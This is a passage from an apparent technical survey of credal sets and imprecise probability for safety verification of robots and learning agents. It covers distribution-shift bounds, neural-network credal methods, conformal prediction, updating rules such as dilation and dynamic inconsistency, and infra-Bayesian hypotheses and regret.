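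A limit on the share of bad environments is more sensitive to a shift. Suppose the strongest wind on 459 test days was 10 metres per second. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of training days have more. Suppose the engineer has also proved that the drone meets its safety limit in winds up to 12. A deployment day with more than 12 must then correspond either to a training day with more than 10, or to one whose wind has increased by more than 2. The share of days that can change that much is at most r/2, so the share of bad days is at most

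0.01 + r/2.

This is 6% with a radius of 0.1 metres per second and 51% with a radius of 1. The radius limits only the average change, so a small radius still allows large changes on a few days.

For random disturbances within a mission, the engineer can instead put a ball around the noise distribution at each step and allow the actual noise to follow any distribution in the ball. Nazeri and colleagues cite earlier abstractions of nonlinear systems that use Wasserstein sets in this way.

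If the real shift is larger than the assumed radius, the certified bound no longer applies. An engineer who assumed a radius of 0.1 when the true shift was 1 would report at most 6% bad days, when the true share could be as high as 51%. The engineer could not detect this error from the calculation, which uses only the training data and the assumed radius. The error in a bound on the average may grow gradually with the shift. In the first drone example, a shift of 3 metres per second instead of 1 raises the bound from 1.5% to 2.5%, provided the limit of 0.5 points per metre per second still holds in stronger winds. If the drone loses control above some wind speed, the bound may fail completely.

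Wind records from the first weeks of deployment can show a general increase in wind, but they may easily miss a few extreme days. An engineer who can wait to collect 459 days of data from the new population can compute a new scenario bound and no longer needs the radius for that shift. The radius also covers only differences that the distance measures. If the distance compares only wind speeds, two days with the same wind count as identical even if radio interference cuts off the drone's controls on one of them.

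## Credal sets from neural networks

A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so an engineer can't count what happened after each image and compute a confidence interval. Dividing the images into cells doesn't work either, because even a small image has thousands of dimensions. The usual solution is a neural network, which learns from many images and gives probabilities for a new one.

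The probabilities a network outputs for an image always add up to 1, but training doesn't ensure that they are right for that image. Some researchers therefore use one or more networks to produce a set of distributions. A safety proof can use this set if it contains the true distribution, but the proof's guarantee depends on whether this holds for every image or only on average over many images.

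### Ensembles and single networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, for example from different random starting values. Suppose three networks predict how the robot's next step will end, with the same later failure chances as before (0, 0.2 and 1):

| Network | Normal | Degraded | Failed | Chance of eventual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.036 |
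| 2 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.054 |

Credal ensembling takes the convex hull of these outputs, meaning the three distributions and all their mixtures. The worst case is then the worst value from any single network, 0.054. Other methods keep only the lowest and highest probability of each outcome. As in the earlier example of two disagreeing experts, using intervals raises the worst case, here to 0.070.

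No theorem guarantees that either set contains the true distribution, and *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) treats the hull's validity as unknown. The networks learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. If no training image showed a wet floor, all three may predict that steps on a wet floor are safe, and the set will then be narrow and exclude the true distribution.

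Ensembles also need several training runs. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, get intervals from a single trained network, which computes a score for each outcome and converts the scores to probabilities. For each outcome, their method works as follows:

1. Add the same constant t to that outcome's score on every training image.
2. Find the lowest and highest t for which the likelihood of the training data stays at or above a fraction α of its original value.
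3. Apply these two values of t to a new image. The resulting probabilities are the ends of the interval.

Suppose a network gave a 2% chance of failure on each of 1,000 training steps, and 20 of them failed. With α = 0.15, the interval for this chance runs from about 1.3% to 3.0%, close to an ordinary 95% confidence interval. But the same t applies to every image, so it multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor for each one, here between 0.62 and 1.51. If the network gives a new image a 0.1% chance of failure, the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.15%, however little that image resembles the training data. The fraction α measures fit to the training data and is not an error probability, so α = 0.15 does not guarantee 85% coverage.

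To measure coverage, researchers need images with a known distribution of labels. CIFAR-10H approximates this with labels from about 50 people for each test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures of ten kinds of object. A set covers an image if it contains the distribution of those people's answers. On these images, decalibration did better than three of five earlier methods on coverage and set size together. Coverage here is an average over images, and users can raise it only by accepting larger sets. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off across credal methods in their work on *probly*, a software package and benchmark.

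### Training with several priors and likelihoods

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, which is a distribution over the network's weights, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each output for given weights. Training updates the prior to a posterior. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, use several priors and likelihoods instead of one of each:

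1. Choose the priors and the likelihoods. Different likelihoods can represent different network architectures.
2. Compute a posterior for every pair. The exact calculation is usually too hard, so the program looks for the closest distribution in a simpler family, such as the normal distributions.
3. For a new input, turn each posterior into a prediction and take the convex hull of the predictions.
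4. Report a set of outcomes that has a probability of at least 1 − α under every prediction in the hull.

Three priors and two likelihoods require six posteriors. According to Caprio and colleagues, two to five of each are usually enough.

They note that the true posterior belongs to the set of exact posteriors if the true prior and the true likelihood belong to the chosen sets, but that these assumptions are either strong or very hard to verify. Even if the assumptions hold, the set of approximate posteriors from step 2 may not contain the true posterior, and in an extreme case several posteriors can get the same approximation. A posterior's prediction also averages over the remaining uncertainty about the weights, so it may differ from the true distribution for a given image. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that its final set contains the true distribution, either for each input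 or on average.

Caprio and colleagues also prove that the set is at least as close to the truth as any of its members. This is true of every set and doesn't limit how far the set can be from the truth.

In the image experiments, the four "priors" were four random seeds for one architecture, so the method was close to an ordinary ensemble. The experiments measured the networks' disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of their predictions. On CIFAR-10, this gap grew from 0.145 under light random noise to 0.176 under heavy noise. It was only slightly larger, 0.184, on handwritten digits, which the networks were not trained on. A verifier would have trouble using this number to tell a noisy image from an unfamiliar one.

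### Testing a set with one label per image

Researchers often judge such methods by how useful their uncertainty estimates are. In the *probly* benchmark, several ensembles and credal methods clearly beat a single network at recognising unfamiliar images, but a single network was highly competitive at picking out the images it was likely to get wrong. Both tasks only require ranking images by uncertainty, so a method can do well even if all its intervals are ten times too narrow.

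Real data usually include one label per image, which isn't enough to check whether the set contains that image's true distribution. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, test a weaker property, calibration. A predictor f is calibrated if

P(Y = k | f(X) = s) = s_k for every outcome k.

If a predictor is calibrated, then, for example, 2% of the images it gives a 2% chance of failure end in failure. If the convex hull contains the true distribution for every image, then some mixture of the networks, whose weights may vary between images, equals the true distribution and is therefore calibrated. So if no such mixture is calibrated, the hull does not contain the true distribution for some images.

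The test trains a small network to find the best-calibrated mixture, then measures that mixture's calibration error on separate data. It also draws 100 sets of artificial labels from the mixture's predictions and measures the error on each. The test rejects the credal set if the error on the real labels is larger than about 95% of the errors on the artificial labels.

Jürgens and colleagues applied the test to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used two architectures and two measures of calibration error. Some of the credal sets came from ten separately trained networks, and others came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network to produce different predictions.

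| Type of set | Rejections on CIFAR-10 | Rejections on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate networks | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Dropout | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

On CIFAR-100, the test rejected all six sets with squared error but only two with an error based on KL divergence, so the result can depend on the choice of measure. In some cases, the test also wrongly rejects sets slightly more often than it should, because the small network may not find the best mixture.

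Passing the test is weak evidence. One dropout network passed on CIFAR-10 with only 51% accuracy. A network that gives every image a 2% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated if 2% of images end in failure, even if failure is certain for those images and impossible for the rest.

### Conformal sets of labels and of distributions

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without assuming that the network is right. Its standard form outputs a set of labels. The engineer scores how well each label fits the input, uses a separate calibration set to choose a threshold, and keeps every label that passes. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the label set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

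This probability is an average over inputs. If one image in ten shows a wet floor, the label set can miss the true outcome on half of those images and still reach 95% coverage, provided it contains the true outcome on all the others.

The *probly* benchmark compared average coverage with coverage for individual images, using data with many labels per image. On a collection of mouse-bone images, four conformal methods aimed for 90% coverage and achieved it on average. But only 74% to 79% of the images got a label set with at least a 90% chance of containing the label. On synthetic data, the share was 61% to 64%.

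Even 95% coverage for each image would give little information about the probabilities. The label set "normal or degraded" gives a worst-case chance of eventual failure of 0.24, as does the earlier expert's statement that the step will not fail, because neither distinguishes a degraded step from a normal one. A credal set that contains the true distribution can also limit how often the robot ends up degraded. It can be converted into a label set by taking the smallest group of labels whose lower probability is at least 1 − δ. If the credal set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − α, this label set contains the true label with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ). The credal set can't be recovered from the label set, which doesn't include the probabilities of its labels.

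Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, apply conformal prediction to whole distributions. Their calibration set pairs each input with a distribution over labels, usually from several annotators. In their experiments, the score of a distribution p on an input x is

e(x, p) = Σ p(k) f(k | x),

where f(k | x) is the network's probability for label k. With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the threshold τ is the 50th lowest score. For a new input, the credal set contains every distribution that scores at least τ. This set is closed and convex, and by their theorem it contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α, again on average over inputs.

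The sets can be wide. Suppose τ is 0.70 and network 1 from the earlier example gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A distribution that gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.773, 0 and 0.227 has a score of 0.70, so the worst-case chance of failure is 0.227, although the network's estimate is 0.036. If the network instead gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, no distribution reaches 0.70 and the set is empty. The theorem allows this because empty sets count towards the permitted 5% of misses. A verifier has to replace an empty set with the set of all distributions, or it would have no worst case to compute for the images the network is least sure about.

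Caprio and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, 1,947 dermatology cases and 3,000 images from CIFAR-10H, and the measured coverage matched the target. On the dermatology cases, however, the label sets contained nearly all three risk levels on average, so they would rarely help a doctor.

With few annotators, the guarantee covers only the distribution of their answers. For a robot, each calibration example would need a distribution over next states, which requires many runs from the same state. A simulator can provide these runs, but a real warehouse usually can't. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025) avoids labels by putting a divergence ball around a small model's output and using a large model to set the radius. Any errors in the large model carry over to the calibration.

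### Learning from several training sets

The methods described so far use data from one source. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) start from several training sets, each from a different distribution, such as records from several hospitals. One of their constructions fits a distribution to each training set, contaminates each fitted distribution by a fraction ε, and takes the convex hull of the results. They then bound the error rate of a classifier fitted to new data, assuming that the new data come from some distribution in this hull.

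The classical bound for comparison applies when the classifier comes from a finite list H and at least one classifier on the list makes no errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that fits n examples perfectly has an error rate of at most

(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 1,000 classifiers, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 1.2%. The credal bound roughly replaces |H| with the number of classifiers that make errors under at least one extreme distribution of the set. If there are only 100 of these, the bound falls to about 0.9%. The gain is small because the bound depends on the logarithm of this number, even though the example assumes that 900 of the classifiers make no errors under any distribution in the set.

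A second result covers a classifier that is used on a different distribution in the set. It adds the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two members, to the classical limit. A diameter of 0.05 raises that limit from 1.2% to about 6.2%. The Wasserstein bound on distribution shift also adds a term for the distance between distributions.

The bounds assume that the new distribution is in the credal set. Caprio and colleagues leave guaranteeing this, and testing on real data, to future work. A few training sets provide little evidence for the assumption. With four hospitals, the scenario formula gives 99% confidence only that at most 68% of new hospitals are worse than all four.

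### Use in prediction and control

Nearly all of these experiments test classifiers on fixed collections of data. The exceptions are two simulated case studies of credal Bayesian deep learning. In one, Caprio and colleagues predicted the future positions of a racing car and compared their regions with those from an ensemble that averages its networks into one distribution. This table shows how often each region contained the car's whole future path:

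| Target | Averaged ensemble | Credal method |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.8% | 91.4% |
| 95% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| 99% | 93.7% | 97.9% |

The credal method was much better but still missed the two higher targets, even though the test data came from the same racing lines as the training data. Part of its advantage comes from its larger region, which is the union of the separate networks' regions.

In the other study, an artificial pancreas used the predictions for planning. It predicted a range for a simulated patient's blood glucose and chose insulin doses that kept the range away from dangerous levels. The test patients ate meals, which were absent from the training data. When the networks differed only in their random seeds, the credal method reduced the time at dangerous levels by 2.3% to 5.2% compared with the averaged ensemble. When the networks differed in architecture, the results ranged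 from a 4.4% reduction to a 3.8% increase. Neither study computed a bound on the probability of failure over a whole run.

To compute such a bound, the engineer would need the true distribution to be in the set at every step. With 95% average coverage, it may fall outside the set at five steps in a run of 100. Keeping the chance of any miss below 1% requires α = 0.0001 under a union bound. The conformal method then needs at least 9,999 calibration examples, each with its own measured distribution, because with fewer the set contains every distribution. The calibration states must also resemble the ones the robot will visit. A planner chooses actions with low predicted risk, so it tends to choose those whose risk the network underestimates. The engineer would therefore have to fix the policy first and collect the calibration data by running it.

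## Updating a set when observations arrive

The sets described so far represent what an engineer knew before the robot set off. Once the robot is running, it observes alarms, sensor readings and the results of its own actions, and its uncertainty should change with them. For a single distribution, Bayes' rule gives the change. The obvious extension to a credal set C is to apply Bayes' rule to every member. After an event E, each P in C with P(E) > 0 becomes

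P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E),

and these conditional distributions form the new set. Walley called this the generalised Bayes rule.

Suppose a robot's brake has a fault with probability between 1% and 4%. An alarm sounds on 90% of trips with a fault and on 10% of trips without one. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is between 8% and 27%. After three alarms, if errors on different trips are independent, it is between 88% and 97%. Updating the two extreme points is enough to find these ranges, because conditioning a mixture of distributions gives a mixture of their conditional distributions.

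The rule also suits safety proofs. If the original set contained the true distribution, the new set contains the true conditional distribution, so its worst case is a valid bound on the risk given what the robot has observed. But that bound can be useless, and acting on it can make the robot less safe than if it had made no observation.

### Dilation

Let A be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let B be an independent event whose probability p could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knows both results tells us only that A and B agree, meaning that both happened or neither did. Then

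P(A | agree) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p.

The probability of A was exactly 1/2 before the report, and now it can be anything from 0 to 1. A report that A and B disagree would have given 1 − p, which has the same range. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*.

The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. He argues that if either report will leave us with the range from 0 to 1, we should have that range already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the two reports lead to different sets, even though the range for A is the same. After "agree", A is certain to match B, and after "disagree", A is certain to be the opposite of B. It also compares the set to a group of people who each have a precise opinion about B. They all start with a probability of 1/2 for A and disagree about A after the report, although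 none of them has reasoned badly.

Dilation looks less strange if A means "the corridor is blocked" and B means "the sensor is right". The sensor then reads "blocked" exactly when A and B are both true or both false. If we know nothing about the sensor's accuracy, its reading shouldn't leave us with a firm 50%. If we know the accuracy is between 70% and 95%, then after a "blocked" reading the probability that the corridor is blocked is also between 70% and 95%, which is less precise than the original 50% but more useful.

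Dilation can also lead a maximin agent to pay to avoid information, a problem Elga noted. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays 1 euro if A happened. Before the report, its expected gain is 10 cents. After either report, its worst-case expected result is a loss of 40 cents, so the agent refuses it. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 10 cents not to hear the report. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent with precise probabilities worse off in expectation.

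The agent could also hear the report and buy the ticket regardless of what it hears. This policy has an expected gain of 10 cents under every distribution in the set. The loss comes from choosing again after the report, using only the conditioned set.

### Belief inertia

Some sets never narrow, however much data arrives. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one tenth are. Someone with no evidence about which is true might use every prior probability x from 0 to 1 for "all green". After one green draw, x becomes

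x / (0.1 + 0.9x).

This is the same as multiplying the odds of "all green" by ten. The table shows the effect of several green draws, with the marble returned each time:

| Prior for "all green" | After 1 green draw | After 3 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.910 | Almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.999 | Almost 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

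For every prior strictly between 0 and 1, the updated probability approaches 1 as green marbles are drawn, but smaller priors need more draws. After any number of green draws, there are priors small enough that their updated probabilities are still near 0, so the range is still 0 to 1 even after four billion. Removing the two endpoints doesn't help, because priors arbitrarily close to 0 remain.

Rinard concludes that the full range should not represent complete ignorance. She also compares the urn whose contents are a mystery with a second urn that we know is all green. We should be more confident of drawing green from the second urn, so no distribution in the set should make green certain for the mystery urn. She proposes instead that we state only which probabilities are clearly too extreme, such as those below 0.00001 or above 0.99999. If the smallest prior for "all green" is 0.00001,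 eight green draws would raise its lower probability to 0.999.

Walley accepted the inertia, regarding the set of all priors as a trivial model that naturally gives trivial results. He recommended sets that are nearly as wide but still allow learning from observations. His imprecise Dirichlet model, described earlier, allows this because real observations soon outweigh its few imaginary ones.

### Discarding distributions that predicted badly

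Another remedy is to change the update rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests removing priors that gave the data an extremely small probability, an idea inspired by the work of Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo. Suppose we keep a prior only if it gave the data at least a tenth of the highest probability that any prior gave. After three green draws, this removes every prior below about 0.099. Conditioning the remaining priors on the draws gives posterior probabilities from 0.991 to 1.

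The strictest version, the maximum likelihood rule, keeps only the priors that gave the data the highest probability. After a single green marble, only the prior that assigned probability 1 to "all green" remains. One draw thus replaces complete ignorance with certainty, although the other urn would produce a green marble one time in ten.

Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, develops a more general rule that keeps the conditional beliefs a person is more confident in and gives up those the person is less confident in. The generalised Bayes rule and the maximum likelihood rule are both special cases, but the general rule avoids their trouble with complete ignorance. It requires the person's confidence in each belief as an extra input.

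The danger for a safety proof is that the discarded distribution was the true one. A cut-off of a tenth has no error probability, unlike the confidence sequences used earlier to learn transition probabilities. Those sequences also have no inertia, because they test the candidate values directly and need no set of priors over them.

### The two-stage urn

Conditioning can also make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a player bets on a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The player wins if the ball is yellow, and can also choose red or black as a second winning colour. Before choosing, the player will hear whether the ball is yellow.

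The maximin plan is to choose black, because "black or yellow" has a lower probability of 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3. Then the player hears that the ball is not yellow. If q is the original probability of black, which may be anything from 0 to 2/3, the generalised Bayes rule gives

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + q),

which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the player switches to red. A player who always does this wins on red or yellow, and the guaranteed chance of winning falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

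This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency, and its cause is more general than the maximin rule. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, compare this game with another in which yellow wins nothing. In that game most people would plan to choose red, as in Ellsberg's original bets. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the two games are identical. An agent that considers only what can still happen must make the same choice in both, so it must abandon one of the two plans.

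The maximum likelihood rule has the same problem. "Not yellow" is most probable if all 60 uncertain balls are black, so the rule keeps only that distribution, under which black has a 2/3 chance. The player then chooses black in both games, which matches the plan only in the game where yellow wins.

If an engineer proves a bound for a plan but lets the robot recompute its maximin action after each observation, the bound applies to the original plan rather than the policy the robot follows. The verifier has to analyse that policy, including any replanning.

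### Changing the set or committing to a plan

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) keep the generalised Bayes rule and restrict the set instead. They prove that an agent who follows maximin at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent conditions every member. A set is rectangular if any allowed probabilities for the next observation can be combined with any allowed probabilities for what follows it, much as in a robust MDP.

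The urn's set isn't rectangular. If yellow is impossible, then 60 balls are black, and red has a conditional probability of 1/3. A rectangular set must also combine "yellow is impossible" with a conditional probability of 1 for red, as if all 90 balls were red. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one gives these bounds:

| Winning colours | Lower probability, original set | Lower probability, rectangular set |
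|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The player now plans to choose red in both games and sticks to that plan. But the larger set no longer reflects the fact that exactly 30 balls are red, and the player gives up the plan that wins with probability 2/3. Epstein and Schneider recognise this drawback and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. The enlargement also depends on what the player learns first. If the player first learned whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular.

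In other settings, a rectangular set has no drawback. One of their examples is a process that moves up or down at each step, where the chance of moving up always lies in the same interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6, whatever happened before. An interval MDP has the same structure if nature chooses the transition probabilities again at every visit to a state, so conditioning causes no reversals as long as the agent observes the state. Reversals can occur when the same unknown affects several steps, as with a worn tyre or the fixed contents of an urn.

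Another remedy is to choose a complete policy at the start and never reconsider it. The player keeps the 2/3 guarantee, and the set doesn't change. However, the policy must cover every possible sequence of observations. With ten yes-or-no observations and a choice between two actions after each, there are 2,046 possible histories and 2^2046 deterministic policies. The policy also gives the robot no instructions for observations the model left out.

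Hanany and Klibanoff look for updates that reproduce the original plan without an explicit commitment. They condition only some of the distributions, selected according to the choice the agent faces. In their version of the urn, which has narrower uncertainty, conditioning every distribution puts the probability of the known colour between 4/9 and 4/7. To preserve the plan, the agent keeps only the distributions that put this probability at 1/2 or more in the game where yellow wins nothing, and at 1/2 or less in the game where yellow wins. A probability of exactly 1/2 would work in both games. But if each game also offers a safe alternative that pays 19/36 whenever the ball is not yellow, the probability must be at least 19/36 in the first game and at most 17/36 in the second. No distribution satisfies both limits, so the update has to depend on the game.

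Hill (2020) argues that the usual formal statement of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a more adequate one does not conflict with ambiguity aversion.

### A-measures

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed update rules for sets of distributions in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). In one family of these rules, as Pires describes it, an agent comparing two actions after an event E supposes that both would have led to the same outcome h if E had not happened, then ranks the two complete plans by its original preferences. If h is what the agent would have received, the new ranking agrees with the old plan. In the urn example, the player who wins on yellow compares "red or yellow" with "black or yellow" and still chooses black.

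Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for setting h to the best possible prize. This suits a pessimist, who is then disappointed that E happened. Setting h this way gives the maximum likelihood rule, which is why that rule preserved the plan only in the game where yellow actually wins.

Infra-Bayesianism turns the same idea into a calculation that an agent can repeat after every observation. Its basic object is the a-measure, short for affine measure. An a-measure is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale λ ≥ 0, together with a constant c ≥ 0. It gives a payoff f the value

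λ E_μ[f] + c.

An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and c = 0. An agent with a set of a-measures uses the lowest value that any of them gives. The set is an infradistribution if it meets further conditions, including that a guaranteed payoff of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 has value 1.

After an observation, the agent updates each a-measure as follows:

1. Remove the outcomes that the observation rules out, without rescaling the probabilities that remain.
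2. Add to the constant the expected payoff that the removed outcomes would have given.
3. Once this is done for the whole set, shift and rescale all its a-measures together so that payoffs of 0 and 1 again have values 0 and 1.

Because the update doesn't rescale each distribution's probabilities separately, a distribution that assigned the observation a low probability has less influence on the comparison between actions. The constant includes the value of the branch that did not happen.

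In the game where yellow wins, a distribution with probability q for black gives yellow a probability of 2/3 − q. Learning "not yellow" leaves a measure of 1/3 on red and q on black, and the constant becomes 2/3 − q. The two extreme distributions then give these values:

| Original probability of black | Constant | Value of choosing red | Value of choosing black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
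| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 |

The worst case is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as before the observation. The player therefore chooses black, and the reversal disappears. Step 3 changes nothing because payoffs of 0 and 1 already have the right values. In the game where yellow wins nothing, the constants are all 0, and the player chooses red as planned.

Choosing black gives the player a 2/3 chance of winning over the whole game, even if the urn contains no black balls. In that case 60 of the 90 balls are yellow, and the player wins whenever a yellow ball is drawn and loses only on the 30 red balls.

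For a single distribution, the constant is the same whatever the agent does next. Step 3 removes it, and Aryal and colleagues note that the update reduces to Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the constants can differ, and applying the same shift to all of them cannot remove the differences.

### How the update depends on the goal

The constant depends on the payoffs in the branch that did not happen, and so on what the agent would have done there. Kosoy and Diffractor show this with two environments. In both, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says when the coin lands tails, but when the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them.

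| Says on tails | Says on heads | Average in COPY | Average in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so updating by the generalised Bayes rule gives no information about which one is real. Each answer then earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so maximin ranks the two answers equally. The infra-Bayesian update can rank one above the other because its constants depend on what the agent would have said on tails. If the agent would have said "tails", the constants are 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, and "tails" is the better answer after heads. If it would have mistakenly said "heads", the constants are 0 and 0.25, and "heads"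 is the better answer.

Unlike Bayes' rule, the infra-Bayesian update depends on the agent's goal, so two agents with the same initial set and the same observations can end up with different sets. An engineer who updates a robot's set for the goal of fast delivery therefore can't reuse the result to check the risk of a spill. The engineer has to redo the update from the original set and the record of observations. The agent also has to compute expected payoffs for branches that can no longer happen, which conditioning never requires.

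The raw update in steps 1 and 2 is manageable. It is linear, so Aryal and colleagues track only the extreme points of the set and ignore the mixtures between them. Their program, the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent, handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

The rule also conflicts with the principle, which many people find obvious, that only what can still happen should matter. Epstein and Schneider make this principle an axiom, so they must enlarge the urn's set to get consistency. Infra-Bayesianism drops the principle and keeps both the original set and the plan.

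The right update for a safety specification depends on whether its limit applies to the whole game or to what follows an observation. In the game where yellow wins, if the limit is a 1/3 chance of losing over the whole game, only black meets it. If the limit is a 2/3 chance of losing given everything the player has seen, only red meets it after "not yellow", because black might then be certain to lose. The infra-Bayesian value of 2/3 for black is correct for the whole game, but a verifier that treated it as the chance of winning after "not yellow" would approve a choice that might have no chance of winning.

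## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and learning without a correct model

The infra-Bayesian update is part of a larger theory of learning, which is meant to prove that an agent will learn to act well even if none of its hypotheses fully describes the world.

Most theorems about Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses and has a positive prior probability. The learner's predictions then eventually match what happens under the policy it follows. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows how predictions can fail without realizability. A learner treats a sequence as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and after h heads in n tosses it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the sequence really alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles at 1/2, which matches the long-run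 frequency. But if the sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the learner ends each run by giving about 2/3 to the side that won't appear at all in the next run, and more data doesn't help because the runs keep getting longer.

### Why the true model is missing

Adding more hypotheses would fix the coin example, but the real world contains the agent itself, so it is too complex for the agent to model completely. The agent can't even predict its own actions perfectly, since it could look up the prediction and do the opposite. The same problem arises when agents model each other. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that would include a perfect model of Bob himself.

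A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that a learner may not need to compute its hypotheses in full. Suppose a learner must work out whether an unknown function returns the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell them apart by testing the function on a network where every point is connected to every other, since both answers are then obvious. The reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived, arguing that a class of hypotheses is very unlikely to be possible to write down, feasible to learn and broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe all at once. That seems right for an agent in the open world, though a robot in a sealed test cell may come close to realizability.

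### Hypotheses about part of the world

A learner might face a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern it can represent. An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability to every bit, so all the learner's hypotheses may be wrong about the odd bits, even those that are right about the even ones.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor, respond by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. The hypothesis "every even bit is 1" allows only one distribution at even positions, the one that makes a 1 certain. At odd positions it allows every distribution, and nature chooses among them. Several such hypotheses can be true at once. "Every fourth bit is 1" is also true of this sequence, but less useful.

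A hypothesis Λ maps each policy π to a credal set Λ(π) of probability distributions over complete histories of actions and observations. The general theory also allows other kinds of infradistribution. An ordinary environment gives one distribution for each policy, so each of its credal sets has one member. If the agent's actions are guesses about the next bit, Λ(π) for the even-bit hypothesis contains every distribution in which the guesses follow π and the even-numbered bits are all 1.

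The set depends on the whole policy because other agents may predict what the policy will do. Gelb's example is a bookmaker, again called Omega, with two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega knows the answers, can predict how its opponent would bet, and chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers expects to gain 5 cents. But the bettor would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega can ask a question that the bettor gets wrong, so the bettor loses 47.5 cents on average.

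An infra-Bayesian agent can leave Omega's choice unspecified and judge each option by its worst case. Every way of betting has a negative worst case, so the agent refuses to bet. A Bayesian agent could also refuse, but only with a hypothesis that links Omega's choice to the bet and the answers.

Partial hypotheses can also simplify a model that is too large to use. The introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes merging the states of an MDP into coarser ones and letting nature choose whatever the merger leaves undetermined. A guarantee for the coarse model then holds for the full one, as it does when a continuous space is divided into cells.

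### Infra-regret and learnability

Let U be the agent's discounted average reward, (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where γ is the discount factor. The value of a policy under a hypothesis is its lower expectation:

V(π, Λ) = min over P in Λ(π) of E_P[U].

The policy's infra-regret is the gap between this value and the best value that any policy could guarantee under the same hypothesis:

Regret(π, Λ) = max over π′ of V(π′, Λ) − V(π, Λ).

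A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is one policy for each γ such that, for every hypothesis in the class, the regret approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The policy can't depend on which hypothesis is true, so the agent has to learn which one is true or do well without knowing. When γ is close to 1, it has time to do so because early mistakes make up a small part of the average.

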